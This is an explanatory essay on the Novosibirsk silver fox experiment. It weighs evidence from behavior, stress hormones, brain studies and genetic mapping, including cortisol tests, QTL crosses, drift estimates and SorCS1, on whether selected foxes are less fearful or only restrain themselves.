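On March 28, 1974, Trut moved into a small house on the fox farm with Pushinka, an elite vixen from about the fifteenth generation. Pushinka had just turned one and was a week or two from giving birth. She could go anywhere in the house. Trut, Kuzhutova and a few others took shifts recording what she did.

At first Pushinka raced through the rooms and refused food until Trut gave her some cheese and apple. According to Science First Hand, Trut's daughter and a friend slept on the floor that night, and Pushinka crept under their blanket and fell asleep. For several days she alternated between extreme nervousness and curling up next to Trut on the bed. After about a week she settled down. She lay at Trut's feet, went for walks and rolled over to have her belly scratched. On April 6 she gave birth to six pups, carried one to Trut and laid it at her feet. When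 Trut put the pup back in the den, Pushinka brought it out again.

A fox that was only restraining an urge to bite would have had many occasions to give in during those first days. Pushinka was in a strange place, close to giving birth and surrounded by people at all hours, and she could not retreat to her own cage. She was frightened, but more of the house than of the people in it, since she went to them when she was upset. Her later behavior is weaker evidence of inherited temperament, because months of living with Trut would have tamed many foxes.

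On the evening of July 15, Trut was reading on a bench outside with Pushinka at her feet when they heard footsteps. Pushinka ran toward the sound and barked like a guard dog. The footsteps were those of the night guard on his rounds. Trut spoke to him calmly, and Pushinka stopped. Trut had never seen Pushinka behave aggressively toward a person before, and never heard her bark again.

Trut took the outburst as proof of doglike loyalty, but Pushinka may equally have been defending the house or her 14-week-old pups, or reacting to a sudden noise. Whatever the cause, selection had not removed her ability to threaten a human. It seems instead to have made her treat people as a threat in far fewer situations. The outburst could also have been a failure of restraint, but that seems less likely, because an urge to attack that surfaced once in three and a half months, and ended when someone spoke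 quietly, was at least very hard to provoke.

Pushinka was only one fox, and a favorite of the staff. No unselected vixen lived in the house for comparison, and Pushinka was attached to the person who judged her behavior.

Other reports from outside the cage test are briefer and mixed. Trut recalls that when Belyaev brought an army general to the farm, an elite vixen ran out of her open cage, lay down, and let him stroke her head for a long time. Foxes that escaped for days all came back. Trut adds that they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have returned for food. She and other researchers also raised several pups in the laboratory or at home, and found them good-tempered and able to bond strongly with people. But Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues also describe foxes from the tame line that are timid in an enclosure. They run after a person and stop half a meter away,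 waiting for the game to go on, but avoid the person's hand. They seem to want company but still fear touch, so selection has not removed fear of people from every fox in the line.

### Following a pointing finger

Brian Hare, who studies animal cognition, tested whether the foxes could read human signals, a skill the breeders had never selected for. He had found that dogs, including young puppies with little experience of people, could find hidden food by following a person's pointing or gaze, while chimpanzees and wolves did badly. Hare thought that early humans had favored dogs that understood such signals. His mentor, the primatologist Richard Wrangham, suggested that the skill might be a by-product of tameness, and the two made a small bet. Hare expected both tame and unselected foxes to fail, since nobody had bred either for reading signals, while Wrangham expected the tame foxes to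 do as well as dogs and the unselected foxes to do worse.

Hare tested 75 fox pups many times each. In one task, an experimenter hid food under one of two containers, then pointed and looked at the one with the food. A pup that ignored the signal would choose correctly half the time. Another task tested whether the pup would touch the same toy that Hare or his assistant had just touched. Tame pups did at least as well as dog puppies on these tests and much better than the unselected pups, so Wrangham won the bet. Hare and colleagues published the findings in 2005, but the account in Nautilus doesn't include success rates.

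Kukekova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a tolerant temperament has to come before such social skills can develop. An unselected pup may be able to read a pointing finger but be too worried about the person to look for food. If so, the test indirectly measures fear. If the selected pups had been as frightened as other farm foxes and merely froze, they should have done no better than the unselected ones, so the result is evidence against the idea that they were only restraining their fear. It is weaker evidence against a restrained urge to attack, which need not stop an animal from noticing where someone points.

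Animals can also learn to use human signals through long experience with people. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes this ability in dolphins and seals, which are not domesticated, but the most impressive animals had usually worked closely with people for years. The fox comparison therefore depends on how well handling was controlled. Even with equal handling, a pup that enjoys company may learn more from each meeting than one that backs away.

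### The calls foxes make to people

Svetlana Gogoleva and Trut compared the sounds that tame and aggressive foxes make. The tame foxes make calls that the aggressive foxes do not, and Trut compares these calls to human laughter because of how the sound rises and falls. This acoustic similarity does not show what the foxes feel.

These calls are less independent of the selection test than Hare's result, because whining and whimpering counted toward the top tameness classes and the breeders were therefore partly selecting for sounds. The calls are still hard to reconcile with restraint, because a fox holding back an attack might well be silent but would have no reason to call a person over.

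### Other foxes and unfamiliar objects

Selection might have changed only how foxes respond to people, or made them less fearful and aggressive in general. There is some evidence for the wider change. Kukekova and colleagues describe tame foxes as playful and friendly with other foxes, and report that they keep playing as adults, whereas unselected foxes stop after the juvenile period. Tame foxes also begin to fear unknown stimuli of all kinds at nine weeks or later, instead of at six. According to a Nautilus photo caption, the two tame foxes pictured play with almost anything they can get into their mouths.

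But tame foxes still show fear and aggression in some situations. Tame pups snarl at one another over a handler's attention, and Pushinka panicked in an unfamiliar house. The foxes also still react differently to people they know and to strangers. These observations don't measure how general the change in temperament was. To measure that, researchers would have to count fights in matched groups of tame and unselected foxes, and time how long adults from each line take to approach a new object when no person is present.

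Nearly all the evidence also comes from the farm where the foxes were born. Pushinka's house stood on the farm, and Hare traveled there to test the pups. In 1999 Trut wrote that the institute had sold foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders and planned to sell pups as pets, which she expected to provide some informal experiments. A formal experiment would place tame and unselected pups in ordinary homes at the same age and give them the same care. Months later, strangers who did not know each fox's line would visit, handle it and startle it. If the tame foxes had only been restraining themselves under the farm's routine, they would be more likely to bite in a home than at the farm.

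## Stress hormones, serotonin and the brain

The breeders in Novosibirsk selected foxes by their behavior and never by their hormone levels. Hormone levels therefore give a partly independent check on whether the tame foxes are less afraid or only hiding their fear, because a frightened fox releases stress hormones even if it keeps still.

### From the brain to the adrenal glands

The slower of a mammal's two main stress responses runs through the hypothalamus, the pituitary and the adrenal glands, which together form the HPA axis. Hekman, Johnson and colleagues (2018) describe its steps in *Anterior Pituitary Transcriptome Suggests Differences in ACTH Release*. When an animal perceives a threat, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH). CRH reaches the pituitary gland just below and binds to receptors on certain cells. These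 cells make a large protein called POMC, which enzymes cut into pieces, including adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH).

The cells store ACTH in small packets. CRH raises the level of cAMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, which helps to raise calcium. The rise in calcium makes the packets empty into the blood. ACTH travels to the adrenal glands above the kidneys, which release glucocorticoids, mainly cortisol in foxes. Cortisol makes the liver produce and release sugar and makes other tissues take up less of it, which leaves more for the brain. It also acts on the brain and pituitary to end the response.

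In the faster response, the sympathetic nerves release norepinephrine within seconds and prompt the core of the adrenal glands to release more. Norepinephrine raises blood sugar too. Both responses start in the brain but use different glands and hormones, so an animal that reacts weakly in both is probably less alarmed to begin with.

Cortisol is a better check for hidden fear than for hidden aggression. *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* (Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which unfamiliar male pigs fought each other. The more aggressive pigs had more sugar and norepinephrine in their blood, but cortisol was unrelated to aggressiveness. A fox that wanted to attack people but did not fear them might therefore have normal cortisol levels.

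### Cortisol before and after handling

Researchers in Novosibirsk reported lower adrenal activity in the selected foxes as early as 1974. Later studies found that tame foxes had less ACTH in their blood at rest than aggressive ones. Under stress, the tame foxes' ACTH and cortisol rose less and returned to normal sooner.

Comparing these two lines can't show which of them changed. Selection for hostility might have raised stress hormones in the aggressive line without changing them in the tame line. Two recent experiments also included unselected foxes. Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues (2023), in *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*, had a person hold each fox for 15 minutes. Gulevich and colleagues shut each fox in an animal carrier for 10 minutes.

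| | Held by a person | Shut in a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 11 males per group, 6–7 months old | 8 adult females per group |
| Resting cortisol in tame foxes | Lower than in aggressive foxes, not clearly different from unselected ones | Lower than in both other groups |
| Cortisol right after the stress | Rose in all groups, least in tame foxes and most in aggressive ones | Rose in unselected and aggressive foxes, with no detectable rise in tame ones |

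Both results count against the possibility that tame foxes were as frightened as other farm foxes and merely kept still. The 15-minute hold is the more direct test because the foxes could not escape contact with a person, which was what they were supposed to fear. According to Alexandrovich and colleagues, nobody had picked these foxes up during selection, and they had always been able to avoid close contact. The tame foxes' cortisol still rose, so they were not indifferent to being held.

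The difference between tame and unselected foxes matters most. The unselected foxes in the carrier experiment were close to neutral, scoring between −0.75 and +1 on the behavior test, while the tame foxes scored at least 4.

The experiments gave conflicting results for resting cortisol. The researchers tested different sexes and ages and measured the hormone by different methods, and with eight or 11 animals per group they could easily have missed a modest difference. The tame foxes' cortisol showed no clear rise in the carrier, but with groups this small they may still have had a slight response.

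The kind of stress also matters. Alexandrovich and colleagues cite an experiment on rats bred for high or low anxiety. The anxious rats had the stronger hormonal response when researchers confined them, but the weaker one when they faced another rat. Tame foxes had a weaker response than unselected foxes to both kinds of stress, but each time people had to catch the foxes and put them in the carriers. A loud noise with nobody in sight would be a better test of whether tame foxes are calmer in general or only less afraid of people.

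Blood sugar provides weaker evidence of the same difference. In 12 males and 10 females per group, Gulevich and colleagues found that tame foxes had lower resting blood sugar than either other group. Time in the carrier did not change it in tame or unselected foxes, and in aggressive females it was above the resting level only two hours later. The researchers then injected sugar into five females from each group, and the total rise in blood sugar over the next two hours did not differ between groups. The tame foxes' lower blood sugar therefore does not seem to come from clearing sugar unusually fast. Lower stress hormones are a more likely reason.

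Across all the foxes, those with higher tameness scores had less sugar in their blood. That correlation adds little, because it pools three groups that already differ in both tameness and blood sugar. To show that the two are related among individuals, researchers would have to find the same correlation within the tame line, but nearly every fox in that line now has a high score.

### The step that changed in the pituitary

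Tame foxes could have less ACTH in their blood because they make less of it, release less of it, or have fewer pituitary cells that produce it. A 2004 study found similar amounts of ACTH in the pituitaries of tame and aggressive foxes. It also found similar amounts of POMC messenger RNA, which cells use to make the precursor of ACTH. Hekman and colleagues measured the messenger RNA again with a newer method. They took pituitaries from six tame and six aggressive males, each from the extreme of its line, and counted the RNA from 18,940 genes. POMC was by far the most active gene, and its activity did not differ between the lines. The two studies agree, so it is unlikely that tame foxes make less of the precursor.

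The activity of 346 other genes, just under 2 percent, did differ. The researchers set their threshold so that about 5 percent of these, roughly 17 genes, should be false positives. Many of the 346 genes help control cAMP or the release of stored packets. Others help cells extend small projections, which some pituitary cells use to reach blood vessels and one another. These projection genes were mostly more active in the aggressive foxes, as one would expect if their pituitaries release more hormone. Hekman and colleagues found no clear difference in the genes that determine how many cells become ACTH producers. They conclude that selection may have changed how ACTH gets into the blood.

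The evidence for this is suggestive. No gene differed as much as twofold, and some differed in an unexpected direction. For example, the tame foxes had more RNA from the gene for vasopressin, a hormone that increases ACTH release. That may be a technical error, because the researchers matched the fox RNA to the dog genome and could have confused the vasopressin gene with the similar gene for oxytocin. When they remeasured nine genes by a second method, eight differed in the same direction as before, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Simpson (2020), in *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to the study, points out that such a check confirms the data but not their interpretation. In *The fox and the cranium*, published by Genes to Genomes, Hekman herself calls the study correlational and a first step, to be followed by tests on living cells.

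### Low cortisol as an effect of feeling safe

A fox might have low cortisol because it feels safe with people. Selection could have reduced the foxes' fear in some way that didn't involve the HPA axis, and their cortisol would then have fallen as a result. In that case, selection wouldn't have tamed the foxes by weakening their stress response, but it would still have changed their temperament, since an animal that feels safe has no fear to suppress.

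Low cortisol would be weaker evidence of reduced fear if selection had instead changed the pituitary so that it releases less ACTH. A tame fox could then be as frightened as any other and still have low cortisol. The pituitaries of tame foxes make as much POMC, the precursor of ACTH, as those of aggressive foxes but apparently release less ACTH, which gives some support to this idea. If a calmer brain were merely sending less CRH, one would expect tame foxes to make less POMC too, because CRH prompts the pituitary both to make ACTH and to release it.

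Norepinephrine is useful here because its release doesn't depend on the pituitary. Gulevich and colleagues cite earlier work in which tame foxes had less of it in their blood than either aggressive or unselected foxes. Reduced ACTH release from the pituitary would not directly explain that difference, but a brain that perceived less danger would. Norepinephrine rises within seconds, so even a "resting" sample partly reflects how the fox reacted to the person who caught it and drew its blood, but that reaction is relevant when comparing fear of people.

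Rats bred at the Novosibirsk institute give a reason to doubt that lower stress hormones cause tameness. The institute selected them for tameness or aggression by roughly the same criteria as the foxes. In earlier generations the tame rats had lower glucocorticoids. After more than 60 generations, according to Alexandrovich and colleagues, the tame and aggressive lines no longer differed in their hormonal response to stress, perhaps because the aggressive rats had adapted. If so, a rat can have a mild hormonal response and still be hostile to people. In the foxes, the hormonal difference has persisted.

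Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could inject tame and unselected foxes with the same dose of CRH. If the tame foxes' pituitaries release less ACTH in response, their blood ACTH should rise less. If their brains only send the pituitary a weaker signal, it should rise about equally in both groups. Researchers could also raise cortisol in tame foxes to the level found in unselected foxes for several weeks and see whether the tame foxes start avoiding people. If they didn't, low cortisol would probably be an effect of their calmness or a side effect of selection, at least in adults.

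### A longer period without fear

Hormones might matter more in pups, whose reactions to people are still forming. Tame pups open their eyes and ears slightly earlier than unselected pups and start to fear unfamiliar things about three weeks later. By Trut's figures, tame pups can see for about 46 days before this fear begins, compared with about 24 days for unselected pups.

During those extra weeks, a tame pup has not yet developed a fear of new objects or people, so it has no such fear to restrain. This delay is some of the best developmental evidence that the foxes' disposition changed. Low cortisol could also be an effect of the delay. A pup that has longer to get to know people before it can fear them may feel safe with them as an adult, and its HPA axis would then have less to respond to when someone picks it up.

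Simpson mentions a broader version of this idea, in which selection delayed development in general, so adult foxes keep some traits of pups. But the pups' eyes and ears open early, which does not fit a general delay. The timing of fear seems to have shifted separately from at least some other parts of development.

Late fear cannot fully explain why adult tame foxes approach people and have a weaker hormonal response when held. A seven-month-old fox is well past nine weeks and could have become wary of people by then, however it felt as a pup. Either early familiarity lasts, or the foxes' fear stays weak after it begins. Researchers could test which is true by measuring cortisol in adult tame foxes that were kept out of sight of people until after nine weeks of age.

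### Serotonin

Nerve cells use serotonin to signal, and researchers have long linked low serotonin activity to impulsive aggression in mammals. *Human Social Evolution* lists higher serotonin among the changes in the tame foxes. Much of the research on this change comes from the physiologist Nina Popova and her colleagues in Novosibirsk. Gulevich and colleagues, who cite Popova's 2017 review, also mention a change in tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that nerve cells need to make norepinephrine and dopamine. They suggest that these brain changes affect the adrenal glands through both the sympathetic nerves and the HPA axis, which would explain why the same animals have lower norepinephrine and cortisol.

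Higher serotonin could reflect either a weaker urge to attack or a greater ability to restrain it. In one common view, serotonin helps animals inhibit impulsive behavior, and selection for quiet foxes might have favored that inhibition. So this finding, unlike the cortisol results, does little to distinguish a changed disposition from inherited restraint. It does make it less likely that selection affected only the adrenal glands or the pituitary, because it concerns the brain itself.

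### Gene activity in the brain

If selection changed the brain, some genes should be more or less active there in tame foxes. The differences researchers have found are small and hard to interpret. For *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* (2007), Lindberg, Björnerfeldt and colleagues studied foxes on a Norwegian farm whose tame line descended from two males and three females imported from Novosibirsk in 1996. The team had already compared many genes in tame foxes and unselected foxes raised in the same conditions, and found only limited differences. Unexpectedly, six of the 14 strongest signals came from genes connected with heme, the iron-containing part of hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood.

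For the 2007 study, the researchers measured these genes more precisely in three brain regions. They used nine tame foxes, 17 unselected foxes, 12 crosses between those two groups, and 12 wild foxes. Four genes were less active in the tame foxes, by factors of 1.5 to 3.1.

The simplest explanation is that the unselected foxes had more blood in their brains. Blood cells also contain hemoglobin RNA, and fear of handling may increase blood flow to a fox's brain. When Lindberg and colleagues allowed for this, the largest difference shrank from 3.1-fold to 1.8-fold. They conclude that selection may also have changed hemoglobin within the brain, which might affect behavior because the body can turn hemoglobin into opioid-like molecules. Even if blood flow explained the whole difference, the study would be another sign that tame foxes were calmer when handled. Chance may also have made this line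 unusual, because it had only five founders.

The researchers had earlier found that living conditions and adaptation to captivity affected gene activity in fox brains far more than selection for tameness did. The most variable hemoglobin gene was 2.7 times as active in the wild foxes as in farm foxes, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from life in the wild or from the unknown time since the animals had died.

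*Hypothalamic transcriptome of tame and aggressive silver foxes* (Rosenfeld, Hekman and colleagues, 2019) reports 70 genes whose activity differed between tame and aggressive foxes in the hypothalamus, the top of the HPA axis. Seven of these also differed, in the same direction, in two other brain regions. A difference found in several regions is more likely to come from an inherited variant that affects the gene throughout the brain than from a temporary local reaction. The variant may not affect behavior, though, because lines bred separately for decades also differ in genes unrelated to tameness. Simpson notes that the hypothalamus and pituitary studies identified different candidate genes. This is unsurprising because the two organs have different functions, but it means that neither study confirms the other's candidates.

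Alexandrovich and colleagues examined the hippocampus, which is involved in memory and helps regulate the HPA axis. They measured the activity of 13 genes in its upper (dorsal) and lower (ventral) parts in seven tame, six aggressive and six unselected foxes. Three genes differed in activity between the groups. One codes for a receptor through which cortisol acts on nerve cells, and it was more active in the lower hippocampus of tame foxes than of unselected ones. In rodents, more of this receptor is associated with less anxiety. The result fits a calmer temperament, but testing 13 genes in two regions makes 26 comparisons, and chance would produce one or two differences at the threshold the researchers used. The gene for a second cortisol receptor, which other researchers had expected to be important in domestication, did not differ in activity.

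The hippocampus also produces new nerve cells in adulthood, and an earlier study had found more of them in tame foxes than in unselected ones. Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because stress usually reduces the production of new cells, and a high rate of production seems to protect the hippocampus from stress. Alexandrovich and colleagues think the tame foxes' weak stress response is probably the main cause of their extra cells, at least at first.

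### Larger brain regions in both tame and aggressive foxes

In *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021), the neuroscientist Erin Hecht and her colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to compare the brains of tame, aggressive and unselected foxes. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more gray matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, than the unselected foxes. Many of the same regions were larger in both, including the hippocampus, parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the amygdala, which is important in reactions to threat. This suggests that tameness and aggression are not opposite ends of one scale in the brain. If they were, a region that was larger in tame foxes should have been smaller in aggressive ones.

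More gray matter in these regions therefore cannot be what makes a fox tame. If the researchers had compared only tame and unselected foxes, they might easily have taken it for a mark of tameness. They would have missed the shared change if they had compared only tame and aggressive foxes, as the pituitary and hypothalamus studies did. According to Harvard Gazette (2021), Hecht and colleagues suggest that fast evolution of behavior may at first happen through increases in gray matter, whichever behavior the breeders favor. Two selected lines are too few to show that this is a general rule, and the unselected foxes may differ from both lines for other reasons.

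The researchers also looked for networks, sets of brain regions whose sizes vary together from fox to fox. One network linking the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum separated the three groups along the scale from tame to aggressive. Another, linking the prefrontal cortex and the hypothalamus, distinguished both selected lines from the unselected foxes. This second result is hard to reconcile with a simple account of the stress response, because the hypothalamus starts the HPA axis, and tame and aggressive foxes resemble each other in this network despite having opposite hormonal profiles. However, a brain scan measures size and shape, and two structures of similar size can work differently.

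Tame foxes' enlarged prefrontal regions are not evidence of self-control, because aggressive foxes, which attack people at the slightest provocation, have them too. In Harvard Magazine's *Canine behavioral specializations reflected in brain structures*, Hecht says that the limbic system governs instinctive reactions such as fight or flight, while the prefrontal cortex regulates voluntary behavior and helps an animal interpret social signals. She placed the changes seen in the foxes up to then in the prefrontal cortex. Taken alone, that could mean that tame foxes still have the urge to attack or flee but have become better at controlling it. However, the published scans also showed changes in the amygdala and hippocampus, which belong to the limbic system.

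## The genes behind tame behavior

The tame and aggressive foxes grow up in the same conditions, so the differences in their hormones and brains must come largely from their DNA. One gene could be responsible, or a few, or hundreds with small effects.

The foxes' silver coat is a single-gene trait. According to Kukekova and colleagues, it comes from a deletion in the agouti gene, and a fox is silver only if it inherits the deletion from both parents. If a breeder crosses a silver fox with a red one that doesn't carry the deletion, all the pups are red. When those pups mate with one another, about a quarter of their offspring are silver. Tameness does not follow this pattern. Most first-generation hybrids between the two lines score between their parents, and the next generation covers the whole range from friendly to hostile. Several genes must therefore be involved, but researchers cannot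 locate them from behavior scores alone.

### Crossing the lines twice

The tame and aggressive fox lines have been bred apart for decades, so their DNA also differs in many places that don't affect behavior, and comparing it is not enough to find the genes for tameness. Crossing the lines removes much of this problem. A first-generation hybrid has one full set of chromosomes from each line. When it makes eggs or sperm, the paired chromosomes exchange pieces, so each of its pups inherits a different mix of tame-line and aggressive-line DNA. If pups with tame-line DNA at a certain spot are friendlier on average than pups without it, a gene near that spot probably affects friendliness. Where the lines differ only by chance, pups with tame-line DNA should be no friendlier than the others.

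In *Mapping loci for fox domestication* (2010), Kukekova, Trut and colleagues applied this method to the 1,003 filmed foxes. Some hybrids mated with one another, and others mated with foxes from one of the original lines.

| Group | Foxes | Average share of tame-line ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Tame line | 83 | 100% |
| Hybrids mated back to tame foxes | 293 | 75% |
| First-generation hybrids | 93 | 50% |
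| Second-generation hybrids | 252 | 50% |
| Hybrids mated back to aggressive foxes | 202 | 25% |
| Aggressive line | 80 | 0% |

The researchers needed a map of landmarks along the chromosomes to follow pieces of DNA from parent to pup. Nobody had yet sequenced the fox genome, so they tried 700 short repeated sequences known from dogs. About 400 also worked in foxes, and later versions of the map have 408 landmarks. Distances on the map are measured in centimorgans, and two points one centimorgan apart have about a 1 percent chance of being separated by an exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes in one generation. The fox map is about 1,550 centimorgans long.

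At each point on the map, a program compares the average behavior of foxes that inherited different DNA there. It calculates the difference relative to the variation among foxes with the same DNA at that point. A high enough value marks a quantitative trait locus (QTL), a stretch of DNA that accounts for part of the variation in a trait measured on a scale. The researchers used the two main scores from the films, one separating tame from aggressive foxes and the other roughly separating bold from shy ones.

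### A region on chromosome 12

In all the crosses combined, the tame-to-aggressive score mapped to fox chromosome 12, somewhere between 10 and 60 centimorgans. That region is only 3 percent of the genetic map, but it would contain about 700 genes if genes were evenly spread.

When the researchers looked only at hybrids mated back to tame foxes, the bold-to-shy score now mapped to the same region, and the tame-to-aggressive score fell short of significance. A bold fox shows its friendliness more clearly than a shy one, so a variant in this region may affect not only a fox's attitude to people but also how openly the fox shows it.

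Researchers mated hybrids back to tame foxes, producing two groups of offspring. The groups had mostly the same hybrid parents but shared only 20 percent of their tame parents, and tame-line DNA on chromosome 12 often had quite different effects in the two groups. One explanation is epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which variants of other genes an animal has. Researchers had already found a network of five interacting locations in the genomes of tame and aggressive rats.

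Part of the region corresponds to a stretch of dog chromosome 5 where dogs differ from wolves in a way that suggests selection. Two of the filmed behaviors, touching the observer's hand and letting the observer touch the fox's belly, mapped to exactly that stretch. The match is suggestive, but the researchers scored 98 behaviors, so one or two could easily have mapped there by chance.

### Different genes for different parts of the test

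The researchers later mapped behavior in 537 second-generation hybrids and analyzed each step of the test separately. According to the University of Illinois, a handler stands near the fox for the first minute, holds the door open for the second, reaches toward the fox during the third, then closes the door and stays nearby for the fourth. The analysis found eight regions of the genome linked to behavior, some with only suggestive evidence, and three pairs of regions that interacted. The regions that affected behavior mostly differed from step to step.

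This helps explain why some hybrids are friendly in one respect and hostile in another. The breeders scored the whole encounter, so the foxes they chose tended to have variants that helped at every stage. Crossing the lines separated these variants, so a hybrid could inherit those that make a fox approach a person without those that make it accept touch.

If one underlying temperament controlled behavior throughout the test, the same regions should have appeared at every step. The lack of overlap is evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because a cross of this size misses most genes with small effects, and which ones it detects is partly a matter of chance. Two steps could depend on many of the same small-effect genes and still show no overlap.

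### How far chance alone can separate two lines

The main weakness of the fox genetics research is that there is only one tame line and one aggressive line. Each is small, and in small populations genetic drift can make a variant common even if it has no effect on behavior.

The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the real herd, partly because a few males father many of the pups. Johnson and colleagues estimated it from the foxes' DNA at 81.5 for the tame line and 38 for the aggressive line. If a variant starts at frequency p in a population of effective size N, the typical change after t generations of drift is

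√( p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t] )

If these sizes had held for 40 generations, a variant that started at 50 percent would typically have moved by 23 percentage points in the tame line and 32 in the aggressive line, and the typical gap between the lines would be about 40 points. These figures are rough because both herds changed in size and the breeders added about 70 ordinary farm foxes to the aggressive line in the 1990s.

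Johnson and colleagues compared 20 foxes from each line at about 48,000 markers, which are single positions in the DNA where foxes can differ. At 68 markers, on 12 chromosomes, they found statistically significant differences of at least 75 percentage points in how common a variant was in each line. Their test shows that the two samples came from different populations, which was already known. Drift of the strength calculated above could produce differences that large at some of the 48,000 markers, although variants that started out rare would have drifted less.

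The researchers therefore checked whether three regions affected behavior in the crosses. They reasoned that a region under selection should affect the behavior of hybrids, whereas a region that differs because of drift should not.

The most statistically significant marker in the comparison was near the end of chromosome 3. The team tested a neighboring marker in 183 more foxes and found that the tame line differed from both aggressive and unselected foxes, so the change had happened in the tame line. But when the researchers extended their map to cover this region, they found no effect on the hybrids' behavior. Even the most significant difference between the lines may therefore have arisen by chance. Johnson and colleagues do not entirely rule out selection there, because the region might affect some behavior or bodily response that the test does not measure.

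On chromosome 14, by contrast, ten of the 68 markers lay within 1.3 million DNA letters of one another, inside a region that did affect behavior in the crosses. The only gene in that short stretch, COUP-TFII, helps shape the forebrain and the amygdala before birth. It is a reasonable candidate for the gene behind the effect, but the region identified by the crosses is much wider and contains other genes.

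The role of chromosome 8 remained unclear. It held 29 of the 68 markers, spread over about 52 million letters of DNA. This region didn't match any of those found for the main behavior scores, but it may be linked to attacking the observer.

### The 2018 fox genome

In 2018 Anna Kukekova and an international team published the first red fox genome, which came from a male hybrid of the tame and aggressive lines. They also sequenced ten tame, ten aggressive and ten unselected foxes less thoroughly, and found about 8.5 million positions where the DNA varied. They divided the genome into 9,151 overlapping windows of 500,000 letters each.

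The team looked for two possible signs of selection. The first was a window of DNA in which all the foxes of one line are nearly identical. Such a window may contain a selected gene, because when selection makes one variant nearly universal, it also carries along the DNA around it. The researchers found 96 of these windows in the tame line, 60 in the aggressive line and 14 in the unselected foxes. The second sign was a large difference between two populations, measured by how much of the variation in a window lay between them instead of within them. In the comparison of tame with aggressive foxes, 275 windows met the team's cutoff, the most extreme 3 percent. At the same cutoff, 106 windows separated tame from unselected foxes, but only one separated aggressive from unselected foxes, probably partly because farm foxes were added to the aggressive line in the 1990s. Merging neighboring windows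 left 103 regions.

Some of these regions are probably due to drift. A cutoff at the top 3 percent will pick out windows whether or not selection has acted. For the windows with little variation, the team set the threshold by shuffling variable positions across the genome. But drift changes neighboring positions together, and shuffling separates them, so a long stretch that lost its variation by chance can look significant. The team expected fewer than one false window per population but found 14 in foxes that nobody had selected for behavior, which suggests that this happened, though selection for fur or fertility might explain some of them.

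The researchers also simulated drift in herds of 120 to 960 animals, mostly over 50 generations. Even the smallest simulated herd was larger than the effective population sizes Johnson and colleagues estimated. If the simulated animals mated roughly at random, the simulations would have understated how far the real lines could drift.

The crosses again provide better evidence. Thirty of the 103 regions overlapped five of the nine regions that earlier crosses had linked to behavior, far more than the team expected by chance. Some of the 30 lie close together and may reflect selection on a single gene, so they are not independent confirmations. But the overlap makes it unlikely that drift produced the whole list.

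The kinds of genes in the 103 regions are much less informative. About 82 percent of the genes in these regions that the team could check are active in the brain, the same share as in the rest of the genome. Some are associated with autism or bipolar disorder in humans, but almost any random list of fox genes would include some that seem relevant to temperament. The regions were near those associated with dog domestication slightly more often than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

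In most of the genomic regions that differed between tame and aggressive foxes, selection had not yet made either line uniform. This is expected if many genes each have a small effect, because choosing tame parents then only slightly favors any one variant.

### SorCS1

The team studied one region on chromosome 15 more closely. Earlier crosses had linked that part of the chromosome to behavior in the last minute of the test, when some foxes keep seeking attention and others avoid the observer. The region contains part of SorCS1, a gene whose protein helps nerve cells move receptors for the chemical messenger glutamate to the connections between cells.

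The researchers tested 25 markers in and around the SorCS1 gene in 64 tame foxes, 70 aggressive foxes and the hybrids. They identified four common versions of this stretch of DNA and compared second-generation hybrids that had two copies of the same version. A higher score means the fox sought more attention.

| Version | Share in tame line | Share in aggressive line | Hybrids with two copies | Average score |
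|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tame version | 61% | 0% | 50 | 0.07 |
| First aggressive version | 7% | 47% | 15 | −0.29 |
| Second aggressive version | 2% | 37% | 40 | −0.55 |
| Version common to both lines | 16% | 10% | 7 | −0.53 |

Hybrids with two copies of the main tame version scored higher than those with two copies of the second aggressive version. No other pair of the three main versions differed significantly. The two groups' scores overlapped widely, and a randomly chosen fox from the tame-version group would seek more attention than one from the other group about two times in three.

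The hybrids are necessary to test whether a version of DNA found more often in the tame line makes foxes friendlier. One version of a stretch just beside SorCS1 made up 40 percent of the tame line's copies and was absent from the aggressive line, but hybrids with two copies of it averaged −0.39, so there was no sign that it made them friendlier.

The evidence for SorCS1 is incomplete. The researchers used the same hybrids in which they had first found an effect on chromosome 15, so finding it again was not independent confirmation. The new result was that the effect seemed strongest at SorCS1. Hybrids with the common tame version of the DNA on the gene's other side also scored higher, averaging −0.09 compared with −0.50 for another version. This difference was not significant, but only 17 foxes had two copies of the tame version, so the responsible gene could still be a neighbor of SorCS1.

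The region on chromosome 15 explains 2.85 percent of the variation in attention-seeking among the hybrids. If experience had no effect, it would take about 35 regions of that size to account for all the variation. Kukekova told the University of Illinois that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene." The function of SorCS1 doesn't help show whether tame foxes have less fear or more restraint, since either could depend on how nerve cells respond to glutamate.

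### Simulating drift through the real family tree

Wang, Pipes and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic responses to selection for tame/aggressive behaviors in the silver fox*, had a better way to estimate drift because the breeders had recorded every fox's parents. The family trees contained 6,670 tame and 1,863 aggressive foxes. The researchers used a method called gene dropping, in which a computer assigns variants to the founders and follows them through every recorded birth, choosing at random which of a parent's two copies each pup receives. Repeating the simulation many times shows how far apart the lines could have drifted by chance. Because it follows the recorded births, the simulation accounts for the shrinking herd, mating between relatives and males that fathered many litters.

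Wang and colleagues examined about 31,000 variable positions in genes active in two brain regions of 12 tame and 12 aggressive male foxes. At 295 positions, in 168 genes, variant frequencies differed between the lines by more than drift could easily explain, with an average difference of 79 percentage points. Six of these positions were in SorCS1. The gene's activity did not differ between the lines in either brain region, so the variants might change the protein or act elsewhere or earlier in life.

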